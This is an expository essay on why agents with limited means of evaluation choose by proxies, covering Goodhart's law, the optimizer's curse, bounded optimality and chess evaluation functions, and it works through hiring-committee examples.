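# Choosing by proxy: why agents with limited means of evaluation select by indirect measures, and when that fails

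## What a proxy is and why evaluation has limits

A proxy is a quantity that an agent can evaluate and uses to choose, in place of something it cares about but cannot evaluate. People choose by proxy when they judge a school by its test scores or a country's welfare by its output, and firms, animals and computer programs do something similar. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied this practice under several names, often to find out when it serves the agent well and when it does harm.

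Suppose a university department wants to hire someone who does good research, and two hundred people apply for the one post. The hiring committee does not have time to read all their work, and even if it read everything, it could not tell which work will matter in twenty years. So it counts each applicant's papers. Good research is the *target*, the thing the agent cares about, written U in formulas. The publication count is the *proxy*, written S. The committee faces *bounded evaluation*, meaning that it lacks the time, energy or means of measurement to evaluate the target for all its options. Choosing by the count for that reason is *proxy substitution*.

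Much then depends on how heavily the committee relies on the count. It relies on the count lightly if it only drops the few applicants who have no papers and reads the rest, and heavily if it hires whoever has the longest list. The effect is stronger when two thousand people apply than when two hundred do, because the longest list is likely to be more extreme. This is called *optimization pressure*. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model it as a threshold. The chooser accepts only states of the world in which the measure reaches some value c, so a higher c leaves fewer states.

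Pressure can also build up over time, even without applicants. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a department that maximizes its own publication count. At first the research improves along with the count. But because the members have limited time, they begin to sacrifice qualities the count doesn't measure, such as significance and originality, and eventually they publish many variations of the same article. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. This outcome, in which pursuing the proxy makes the target worse, is *proxy failure*.

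### Why the target is out of reach

A target can have an exact definition and still be impractical to compute. The rules of chess fix the value of every position under perfect play, but for most positions no player can work out that value during a game. Similarly, a department could define good research as the average verdict of fifty expert readers, but finding that average for two hundred applicants would cost more than the post is worth.

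Other targets become known only after the choice. The committee, choosing in 2026, won't have the information it needs until 2046. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of education. People want it to give students satisfying lives and prepare them for a future job market, but both outcomes arrive long after a school has had to make its decisions. In the meantime, schools track grade averages and completion rates, and may not know how these relate to the later outcomes.

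Some targets cannot be measured directly, now or later. Neth treats this as the key reason for using proxies. Health, for example, depends on many factors, many of which are hard to measure, so a person might use the step count on their phone as a proxy.

The agent can do more about some of these obstacles than others. More staff or a faster computer can shorten a computation. When an outcome arrives too late to inform the present choice, the agent can still use it to check past choices. The department, for example, can look up the people it hired twenty years ago and see whether long publication lists went with good work. When no instrument can measure the target, the agent can't make that check either, and must rely on argument and general impression to judge whether the proxy and target go together. Good research presents all three obstacles, because some of its quality takes a lot of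 work to assess, some becomes clear only years later, and some is beyond what any instrument can measure.

All of this assumes that there is a target. Manheim points out that a committee whose members hold different values may have no coherent goal for a measure to match. This problem is separate from the limits on evaluation, but a proxy can hide it, because members who disagree about what makes research good can still agree that one applicant has fourteen papers and another nine.

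### Estimates, means and rules of thumb

A proxy differs from an estimate, though the two are easy to confuse. An estimate is a guess at the target itself, and whoever makes it revises it when new evidence comes in. The publication count is a separate quantity that the committee may know exactly, and checking it again brings nobody closer to knowing how good the research is. The committee can use the count to estimate quality by looking up how earlier hires with about fourteen papers turned out. If the relation between papers and quality changed, the committee would have to revise that estimate, even though the count would still be fourteen.

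A means brings about the target, as a better laboratory brings about better research, while a proxy only has to correlate with it. People confuse the two because one thing can be both. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who then bases part of the grade on how many questions each student asks. The new rule would help if asking questions caused the learning, but if it was mostly a sign of interest, the rule is likely to produce questions that disrupt the lesson.

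A proxy is a quantity, whereas a rule of thumb is an instruction that may or may not use one. "Hire the applicant with the most papers" uses the number of papers as a proxy, but "interview people in the order in which they applied" uses no proxy. Different rules can use the same proxy. A committee may choose the applicant with the most papers, accept anyone with at least ten, or use the count only to break ties, and the optimization pressure differs in each case.

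### Three kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes proxies by how they differ from the target. Suppose the target U is a function of n features of the world. A *subset proxy* is a function of only k of those features, with k smaller than n. The publication count is a subset proxy if research success consists partly of the amount of published work and partly of other features, such as significance and originality. Neth bases the formal analysis mainly on subset proxies because they follow directly from the limits of measurement. The chooser measures the features that are easy to measure and leaves out the rest.

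A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weight the features wrongly. Suppose the target is U = αx + βy, where the weights α and β express how much the features x and y matter. A chooser who doesn't know the weights may use the plain sum, S = x + y. Say that x is an applicant's research and y is teaching, and that the department cares three times as much about research, so that U = 3x + y. An applicant with x = 4 and y = 0 is worth 12 to the department but scores 4. An applicant with x = 0 and y = 5 is worth only 5 but scores 5, and gets the job. Total fat intake, which Manheim discusses as a misleading measure in nutrition, is a fairly good example of this problem. It gives equal weight to a gram of trans fat, which is harmful, and a gram of polyunsaturated fat, which seems to be beneficial.

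Finally, the proxy and the target may have no feature in common. The chooser cares only about x, measures only y, and relies on a belief that the two are correlated. For example, a committee that ranks applicants by the prestige of their doctoral university uses a *correlated proxy*, because prestige is not part of good research. Neth warns that such correlations are fragile and may disappear once the chooser starts to optimize, even if they have held in the chooser's experience so far.

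What kind of proxy a number is depends partly on the target. If a department values only the quality of its best paper, the publication count is a correlated proxy, because quantity is not part of the target.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

The general study of choosers with limited means goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. In 1955 he set out to replace "the global rationality of economic man" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*), the textbook chooser who knows all the options and can rank all their consequences. Simon wanted a kind of rational behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing capacity they have, in the environments where they live. He called choice under limited information, computation and time *bounded rationality*. This is broader than bounded evaluation,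 which concerns only an agent's inability to work out what its options are worth, because it also covers agents that are unaware of some options or wrong about the odds. The term has spread since, and the encyclopedia now applies it to accounts of how people do decide as well as how they should.

Simon's best-known proposal was *satisficing*. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) define it in *Satisficing* as searching for an alternative that reaches an *aspiration level*, the standard an option has to meet, without optimizing. A committee that satisfices reads applications as they come and hires the first person who is good enough, without checking whether someone later in the pile is better. Bounded agents often need both satisficing, to decide when to stop looking, and a proxy, to decide what to look at. The committee can satisfice on its own reading of the papers, with no proxy. It can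 also maximize the count, which uses a proxy without satisficing, or combine the two by taking the first applicant whose count reaches ten.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about what happens to proxies under pressure comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom that he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation, and expresses surprise that people came to use it seriously.

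Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, and many writers have since attributed it to Goodhart. Her "target" is the figure that people try to reach, so it is a proxy turned into a goal, not a target in the sense of what the agent cares about. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects to the misattribution because Goodhart was making a technical point and was not objecting to targets in general.

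The two sentences differ in scope. Goodhart's is about how control affects the relation between two quantities, and he hedged it with "tend to". Strathern's is about the usefulness of a measure, and she left out the hedge. Neither sentence means that the target gets worse. The correlation between papers and quality can weaken while a department that hires by papers still ends up with better researchers than it would have by choosing at random. The relation between S and U, which Goodhart's law concerns, can weaken without proxy failure, because proxy failure concerns what happens to U.

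### Four ways the relation breaks

The law gives no mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* failure occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Height and basketball skill go together, for example, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people. In the simplest model the proxy is the target plus random noise, S = U + e. An option with a very high S probably has a high U, and probably also a lucky e. If U and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances τ² and σ², the expected value of the target given a score s is

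E[U | S = s] = s · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an applicant who scores 4 above the average should turn out about 2 above it. In this model a higher score always means a higher expected U, so this simple kind of regressional failure reduces the apparent gain without turning it into a loss. It is the one variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

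*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes into a region where the familiar relation between the measure and the target no longer holds. Sometimes the relation itself changes at the extreme. For example, an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance will make the worst storms seem milder than they are. In other cases the relation is the same everywhere, but the chooser has learned a simplified version of it, such as a straight line through points that lie on a gentle curve. The line fits well within the observed range but poorly far outside it, which is where strong selection on the measure leads.

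Both of these require only selection among states that already exist. *Causal* failure requires an intervention in which the chooser acts to raise the measure and thereby changes how it is connected to the target. For example, someone who builds many windmills where the map shows strong wind alters the wind. In the most direct version, the chooser sets the measure itself, as when a teacher changes the marks in the grade book without changing what the students have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal failure can happen even to a chooser who understood the original relation perfectly well, because the chooser's own action changes it.

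*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own goals. The usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as only supposedly historical, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. This kind of failure can also occur without a reward, as long as the second agent knows which measure the chooser will use and arranges matters so that selection by that measure serves its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant link adversarial failure to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's principle that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more people use it for decisions.

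The variants often occur together, and all of them can affect a publication count. The applicant with the longest list has probably had some luck with referees. A list of four hundred papers may reflect a different activity from a list of forty, such as running a large laboratory whose head signs every paper. A department can raise its own count by telling its members to publish each result in three parts, and applicants who have heard how the committee decides will split their results without being told to. Keeping the criterion secret, one of the remedies Manheim considers, would counter the applicants' splitting but not the effect of luck.

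## The argument that bounded agents must select by proxies

The committee counts papers because it is convenient, but it could have read a few applicants' work instead. Its example therefore doesn't show that a bounded agent must select by a proxy. That claim depends on what selection requires.

Herbert Simon came across the problem in 1934 and 1935, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. As Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims but continually argued over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics textbooks, they should have compared what another dollar achieved in each use, but nobody could measure how either kind of spending contributed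 to the aims. The public works official thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation official thought of it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

Simon found the same pattern throughout human decision making. When people cannot tell how their possible actions would affect a goal, they judge those actions by a lesser goal whose connection to them they can see. Organizations do something very close to proxy substitution when, as he put it, they replace abstract goals with "tangible subgoals, whose achievement can be observed and measured". He added that the situation does not determine which subgoal people adopt. Their knowledge and experience influence the choice, and self-interest can too. When he and his colleague Dearborn studied how executives read a business case, the sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem and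 the manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization.

### The argument in steps

Simon describes what people do when they cannot work with the goal itself, but he does not claim that they have no alternative. That stronger claim needs an argument something like the following reconstruction.

1. To select better than chance, an agent needs a signal that varies with the value of its options.
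2. The signal has to reach the agent before it chooses, at a cost the agent can afford.
3. An evaluation of the target costs too much or arrives too late.
4. Therefore the signal by which the agent selects is something other than the target, which makes it a proxy.

The need for a signal follows from elementary probability. If a quantity S is statistically independent of the target U, then E[U | S = s] = E[U] for every value s, so options with a high S are worth no more on average than options with a low S. Cyberneticists credit Ross Ashby with a more general version. As the Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, puts it, the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform, and decisions become arbitrary when there is too little information.

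The condition about timing rules out some perfectly accurate methods. Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, points out that a 24-hour weather forecast is no use if it takes 36 hours to calculate. He imagines a weather bureau that has a proven algorithm for predicting tomorrow's weather, but the algorithm takes a month to run on a bank of supercomputers. The forecasters never use it and instead study the maps, apply their favourite maxims about red skies and aching joints, and vote. These maxims are proxies, and the forecasters rely on them even though they know how to compute the right answer.

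Evaluating a target directly often takes more resources than an agent has, but this is an empirical matter and varies from case to case. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, mention a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. Most cases are less extreme, and an agent that is only moderately short of resources may be able to choose between evaluating a few options directly and evaluating many by proxy.

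### Twenty candidates and twenty hours

Suppose a committee has 20 candidates and 20 hours. A full evaluation of one candidate takes 10 hours and reveals the candidate's exact value. A quick test takes one hour and gives a score that has correlation ρ with that value. Values and scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average.

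With full evaluations, the committee can examine two candidates and hire the better one. The expected value of that person is

E[max(U₁, U₂)] = 1/√π ≈ 0.56.

With the test, it can examine all 20. The highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87, and a candidate's expected value is ρ times the score, so the top scorer is worth

ρ · E[max(S₁, …, S₂₀)] ≈ 1.87ρ.

The test is the better use of the time if 1.87ρ exceeds 0.56, that is, if ρ is above about 0.30. A test with a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in value, but it does as well as a perfect evaluation because the committee can apply it to ten times as many people.

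If the committee finds that both people it evaluates are below average, it can hire one of the other 18 unseen. This option raises the expected gain from 0.56 to 0.68 and the threshold to about 0.36. The size of the budget affects the threshold more. With 200 candidates and 200 hours, the committee could fully evaluate 20 people and gain 1.87, whereas testing all 200 would gain 2.75ρ. The threshold is then a correlation of 0.68, although each method still takes the same time per candidate. The expected maximum rises quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that, so a rough measure that covers everyone has its largest advantage when the alternative is to evaluate only two or three.

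The committee can also combine the methods. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Testing everyone and hiring the top scorer gains 0.93. The committee could instead test ten people and spend the remaining ten hours fully evaluating the top scorer, then hire the runner-up if the top scorer is worth less than the runner-up's expected value. This gains about 1.01. The committee still uses the test as a proxy, but mainly to choose which candidate to evaluate fully.

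### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a committee hires the top scorer out of 20 candidates, using a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the candidates' true quality. It should expect the top score to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, but the person hired to be only about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If the committee takes the score at face value, it will be disappointed, even though it has used the test sensibly.

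Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average for each option taken separately. A candidate worth u scores 0.5u on average, so the committee could make its test unbiased by doubling the scores, but this would increase the disappointment. The winner's doubled score would average 3.73, and the winner would still be worth 0.93. As in regressional failure, the cause is that picking the highest estimate also selects for error.

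In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by that amount on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2. True value can be defined, as it is in the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, as the expected value that someone would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The gap between that value and the agent's estimate then comes from the agent's limited means of evaluation rather than from luck.

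The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the disappointment for three options at increasing separations in true value. When the separation equals one standard deviation of the estimates, the disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.21 and the chooser picks the best option 92 per cent of the time. The 2006 paper reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than it had suggested.

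Their remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the chooser already knew about values of that kind, and to rank the options by the result. When all the estimates are equally reliable and the chooser expects the same of every option beforehand, this lowers high estimates and raises low ones without changing their order. The committee would hire the same person but expect a value of 0.93 instead of 1.87. The correction could still change its decision if it would rather leave the post empty than hire someone worth less than 1.5, because it should then reject the candidate who scored 1.87.

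When some estimates are less reliable than others, allowing for error can change the ranking of the options. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box's label shows the number of coins plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls. One box uses one-sided dice, so its error is zero, and it is labeled 50. The other nine use 20-sided dice and each contain 45 coins, but the highest label among them is 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box contains.

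The remedy needs information that a bounded agent may not have. To shrink a score by the right amount, the committee has to know how widely candidates vary and how closely the test tracks their value, and it can learn how closely the test tracks value only by assessing that value directly for some people. Other readers of the essay objected, fairly, that it was not obvious which prior to use and that a corrected estimate is still an estimate. The quality of the correction depends on how well the chooser knows its own errors, though even a rough correction is likely to be better than none when there are many candidates.

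The same selection effect occurs wherever people pick winners by measured results. In A/B tests, companies randomly give users different versions of a product, and they tend to launch the versions that performed best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that the effects measured for launched versions are often too high. Randomization does not prevent this, because the bias comes from choosing among the results afterwards. Researchers have also rediscovered the problem. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper called "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and overlapped heavily with it.

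### Where "must" is too strong

The example contains a counterexample to the argument, because a committee that fully evaluates two candidates beats chance by 0.56 without using a proxy. Fully evaluating just one candidate gains about 0.40, since the committee can keep that candidate if they are above average and otherwise pick someone else at random. The conclusion therefore follows strictly only if the agent cannot complete even one evaluation in time. An agent that can evaluate some of its options needs a proxy only to distinguish among the rest.

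An agent with few options may be able to evaluate them all, as when a person choosing between two flats visits both. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) begins with this procedure of evaluating every option and keeping the best, which works well when the number of options N is small. When N is very large, the agent can inspect only a much smaller number K. The paper argues that real tasks usually fall into the second group, since an agent faces enormous sets of possibilities even in deciding what to pay attention to.

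Some targets are easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, but finding two such numbers when the third has hundreds of digits can take far longer than anyone has. The searcher never has to accept an answer by proxy, because checking one directly takes almost no effort. But the searcher doesn't have time to check every possibility, so any method that does better than blind trial needs some indication of where to look. That indication may be a proxy or a mathematical fact that rules out most of the candidates with certainty.

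An agent can also rank two options without estimating the total value of either. If one applicant is better than another at both research and teaching, and nothing else matters, the committee should prefer that applicant whatever weights it gives the two qualities. Decision theorists call this dominance. It rarely settles a choice among many options. If research and teaching ability were unrelated, the chance that one of 20 candidates was the best at both would be 1 in 20, and with a third unrelated quality it would be 1 in 400. Good qualities often go together, which makes dominance more common, but the committee must also be able to measure every quality that matters, and often it can't.

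Repetition can reduce the need for proxies when the options stay the same. A commuter with two routes to work can try both for a month and then take the faster one. Travel time is the target, and the commuter measures it directly on each trip. In hiring, however, each round brings new people. A department's record of earlier hires can show how reliable a proxy is, but the department still has to use a proxy to judge this year's applicants.

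Finally, an agent may not need a proxy if someone else has done the evaluation in advance, but this works only if someone was able to calculate the target itself. In 1861 John Stuart Mill answered critics who said that nobody has time to calculate an action's effect on general happiness before acting. He replied that sailors do not calculate the Nautical Almanac at sea but take it with them, already worked out. Dennett accepts this for navigation, where the tables give the true positions of the stars and a sailor needs no substitute, but he denies that ethics has anything similar. No moral theory is as widely accepted as astronomy, none comes with a workable procedure for calculating the answer, and nobody has ever derived the everyday moral rules from a theory the way astronomers derive the tables.

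### Does the agent replace anything?

A Bayesian might object that the committee in the example is pursuing its target, good candidates, and using the score only as evidence of quality. It hires the person with the highest expected value given that evidence, E[U | S]. Since this equals ρS, and ρ is positive, that person also has the highest score. On this view, calling the score a proxy makes ordinary reasoning under uncertainty sound like a compromise.

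The objection would succeed if the agent lacked only information. An agent with unlimited computing power and incomplete evidence should maximize the expected value of the target given everything it knows, and that procedure doesn't replace the target with a proxy. The agent would weigh the test score correctly along with the reference letters, the interview and its own past mistakes. If it learned that the test questions had leaked, it would give the score less weight or none.

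But calculating that expectation takes work too. Suppose the committee knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million, and each combination could in principle have its own expected value. The committee has no data on most of them. Decisions that unfold over time are harder still. Ortega and colleagues note that efficient methods can find the best policy in a known Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. No efficient method finds the exact best policy if the agent does not know the process or can observe only part of its state. Russell and Subramanian conclude more generally that perfectly rational agents, which at every instant maximize expected utility given their information, do not exist outside trivial environments.

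Bounded agents instead calculate an expectation in a simplified model. In an example Simon worked on with Holt, Modigliani and Muth, a factory facing uncertain orders has to balance the cost of holding stock against the cost of changing its output and workforce, and the exact calculation can be intolerably long. If the analyst replaces all the real costs with quadratic ones, the best rule becomes linear and easy to compute, and it requires only a forecast of average sales instead of the full range of possibilities. Simon says this rule is optimal in the simplified world and at best satisfactory in the real one.

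A Bayesian could still call the result an estimate of the target, and it is intended as one. If the agent keeps comparing its simplified model with events and revising it, the agent is estimating, and "substitution" is too strong a word. But when the agent chooses, it ranks its options by a number it can compute, and that number contains errors it has no time to find. The top-ranked option is likely to be one that the errors favour, as in the optimizer's curse. The objection is therefore more persuasive as an account of what a proxy is for than as a proof that bounded agents can do without one.

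### Deciding how to decide

If thinking uses up time or other resources, an agent should presumably take that into account. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971 as "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian). A type II rational committee would find the best way to use its 20 hours and stop thinking when further thought was no longer worth the time.

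Finding the best way to spend 20 hours also takes time. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the committee, without planning, would test everyone and gain 0.93. It could gain about 1.01 by combining the test with a full evaluation. But if it needs two hours of discussion to work this out, it can test only eight people and fully evaluate one in the remaining 18 hours. Its expected gain then falls to about 0.95, only slightly more than it would have gained without planning. Deciding whether to hold the discussion would also take time, as would deciding whether to spend time on that decision, and so on without end.

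Economists call this the regress problem, and Conlisk discusses it in his survey *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). It is awkward for anyone who models a limited agent as one that picks the best decision procedure, because picking the best procedure may be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian say that it often is. They describe an agent with two levels, a lower one that works on the decision and an upper one that chooses which calculations the lower one will run. Choosing the calculations perfectly can take a huge amount of computation, which the definition of type II rationality leaves out.

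In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) let the regress continue through every finite level and beyond. He showed that, properly interpreted, it produces a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including all the ways it could refine its perceptions. In this model the agent chooses the option it perceives to be best. A theorist can therefore assume that a limited agent optimizes over its own perceptions without contradicting the assumption that it is limited. This result establishes only that the two assumptions are consistent. It does not reduce the time the committee needs to decide, and the option an agent perceives as best may still be a poor one.

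### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what is to be optimal. Earlier accounts looked for the best action, or for the best series of calculations leading to an action. They look for the best program. Let M be a machine and L_M the set of all programs it can run. Let E be the environment, and let V(l, M, E) measure how well the machine does in that environment when it runs program l. A bounded-optimal program is then

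l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L_M.

An agent that runs such a program has *bounded optimality*. Computation time already affects V, because the environment keeps changing while the machine calculates, so no separate penalty for deliberation is needed. A program scores badly if it spends too long computing what to do, or too long computing how long to deliberate. The agent does not have to know that its program is optimal, or to have chosen it. The standard applies to the design as a whole, and at least one program in a finite set always meets it.

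The designer then has to find the program, and the designer's time is also limited. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. For more complicated agents, the definition provides a standard of comparison but does not guarantee that anyone can meet it. They find a similar idea in Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department arrives at a procedure for admitting doctoral students. Like them, Dennett concludes that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

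Bounded optimality suggests that good programs are likely to use proxies when limits are tight and options are many. This is weaker than the claim that all programs must use proxies, and much easier to defend. For the committee with 20 hours, ranking applicants by a test may be part of the best available program, and if it is, the fact that the test is not the target is no criticism. Whether it is part of the best program depends on the budget, the correlation between test and target, and the environment E. If applicants begin to train for the test, E has changed, and a procedure that was optimal last year may no longer be optimal.

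### A price on information

Ortega and colleagues treat the limit as a shortage of information instead of time. Their agent starts with a distribution Q over its options, which reflects what it already knows about where the good ones are likely to be. Deliberation changes Q into a new distribution P, from which the agent chooses. The further P is from Q, the more information the agent has had to process. The agent picks the P that maximizes the *free energy*, a term borrowed from physics:

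F[P] = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the relative entropy between P and Q, which measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting point, and 1/α is the price of each unit of that movement. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Σ Q(y) e^(αU(y)).

When α is zero, using information takes too many resources to be worthwhile, so the agent chooses according to Q. As α grows without limit, the resources needed fall to zero, and the agent always picks the best option that Q does not exclude.

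Suppose one of the 20 candidates is worth 1 and the rest 0, and the agent at first has no idea which is which. At α = 0 it hires the good candidate 5 per cent of the time. At α = 3 it does so 51 per cent of the time, which requires processing about 1.3 bits of information. To find the good candidate every time it would need 4.3 bits, the logarithm of 20 to base 2.

The agent can behave this way without solving the equation. It can draw candidates at random from Q and accept each with probability e^(α(U − 1)), so that it always accepts the good one if it draws it and seldom accepts the others. At α = 3 it inspects about ten candidates on average before accepting one, and at α = 5 about 18. Ortega and colleagues simulated this kind of search over a million options. The number of inspections grew roughly in proportion to α, while the gains in utility shrank. The size of the set made no difference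 as long as the proportions of good and bad options stayed the same.

This is an incomplete model of proxy substitution, because Ortega and colleagues assume in their illustration that the agent can evaluate U in a fixed number of steps for any option it inspects. Their agent is limited only in how many options it can inspect. The proxy, if there is one, enters through Q. Suppose a quick test has narrowed the 20 candidates to four, and the good one is among them. With Q spread over those four and α still at 3, the agent hires the good candidate 87 per cent of the time and inspects between three and four people on average. The test has saved it most of the inspections. If the test had wrongly excluded the good candidate, the agent could not have hired that person at any value of α.

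### Selecting by a proxy without maximizing it

The four steps do not require the agent to choose the option with the highest score. When the committee tested ten people and then fully evaluated the top scorer, it hired the runner-up in nearly four cases out of ten, which it would have had no reason to do if its aim had been the highest score.

An agent also doesn't have to value a proxy to select by it. Two committees may hire the same people by the same test for years, even if one uses the score as evidence of ability and the other has come to care about the score itself. The difference will appear only when the test stops working. If the questions leak, the first committee will look for another test, while the second will be pleased with the higher scores. Bounded evaluation explains why an agent uses a proxy, but explaining why it would come to value one requires a further account of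 habit, incentives or training.

The argument also gives no reason to expect the proxy to fail. At a correlation of 0.5, the committee gained 0.93 by using the test, compared with 0.56 from two perfect evaluations. Applying more optimization pressure by testing 200 people instead of 20 would raise the expected value of the top scorer to 1.37. The *proxy loss*, which is how much an agent gives up by maximizing a proxy, depends on what the proxy leaves out and on whether its relation to the target still holds under selection. The relation holds in this example because of two assumptions, that the correlation is the same for exceptional scores as for ordinary ones and that the candidates do not know about the test.

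## Chess programs: a known target that cannot be computed in time

The hiring committee has no way to look up how good a candidate really is. Chess players are better off in principle, because the rules fix the exact value of every position. Computers have calculated and stored that value for positions with few pieces, so researchers can check a program's choices there against the right answers.

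*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained why every position has an exact value. Chess involves no chance and both players see the whole board, so in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A player could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. When White is to move, the position is a win for White if at least one move leads to a win for White, a loss if every move leads to a win for Black, and a draw otherwise.

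This calculation would take far too long from the opening position. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can happen in about 1,000 ways, and a game of 40 moves in about 10¹²⁰ ways. Shannon said that a machine examining a million of these games per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures imply about 10¹⁰⁶ years. A table listing the right move for every position would also be impractical, because there are about 10⁴³ positions.

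Some games have a simple test for whether a position is lost. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a position is lost if every column contains an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary. Nobody knows a comparable test for chess, and Shannon thought there would probably never be one.

### Shannon's evaluation function

Good players still judge positions all the time, by counting pieces, looking at the pawns and seeing how freely each side can move. Shannon turned these habits into a formula. Here ΔQ means the number of White's queens minus the number of Black's, and the other letters work the same way:

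f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM.

The first six letters count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M counts legal moves. The king's weight is larger than all the other terms together, so no amount of material can make up for losing it. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and said the formula needed many more terms.

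Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight and an extra pawn. White's material advantage is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. White also has one isolated pawn and Black has none, which subtracts 0.5, but White has 32 legal moves to Black's 27, which adds 0.5. The score is +1, or about one pawn in White's favour.

Apart from the king term, the formula is a correlated proxy. Having more rooks isn't part of what it means to win, but the side with more rooks usually wins. Shannon warned that the principles behind the formula hold only statistically, and that each probably has exceptions in particular positions.

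The formula also distinguishes between positions that have the same exact value, such as one in which White is a queen ahead and one in which White has a single extra pawn and a long, difficult win. The two are equally good between perfect players, but most people would much rather have the queen against a human opponent. The exact value is therefore the right target for a player who will make no later mistakes, but only approximately right for anyone else.

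### Carrying scores back to the move

A program that applied the formula right after each of its possible moves and chose the highest score would often blunder. For example, it would take a defended knight with its queen, gaining three points just before losing the queen. Shannon solved this by also looking at the opponent's replies, with a method called *minimax*. The program applies the formula only at the *horizon*, the depth at which it stops looking ahead, and carries the scores back, assuming that each side picks its best move.

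Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The formula gives these scores for the nine resulting positions:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score carried back |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +2, +4 | +1 |
| B | −7, 0, +5 | −7 |
| C (queen takes knight) | −6, +3, +3 | −6 |

Black wants a low score, so Black would answer A with the reply that gives +1, B with the one that gives −7, and C by taking the queen, which gives −6. White therefore plays A, which has the highest of the three scores. Shannon's example carries back the same three scores. To look two moves ahead for each side, the program takes the minimum over Black's second moves, then the maximum over White's second moves, then the minimum over Black's first moves, and finally the maximum over White's first moves.

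The program can skip some of this work without affecting the result. Once it has found that A guarantees +1 and that Black can answer B with −7, it does not need to examine the other replies to B. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, uses this method, which is called alpha-beta pruning.

Shannon's formula makes sense only in quiet positions. Midway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, so the score is misleading. Shannon therefore wanted a program to follow exchanges to their end before it applied the formula.

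Search can correct large errors in an evaluation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess-playing neural network that estimated a 12.3 per cent chance of winning and an 82.3 per cent chance of losing in a position where it could force mate by sacrificing its queen. The same network put the chance of winning at 100 per cent when it evaluated the position after the sacrifice, so searching one move ahead would have been enough to find the win.

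### When to think further

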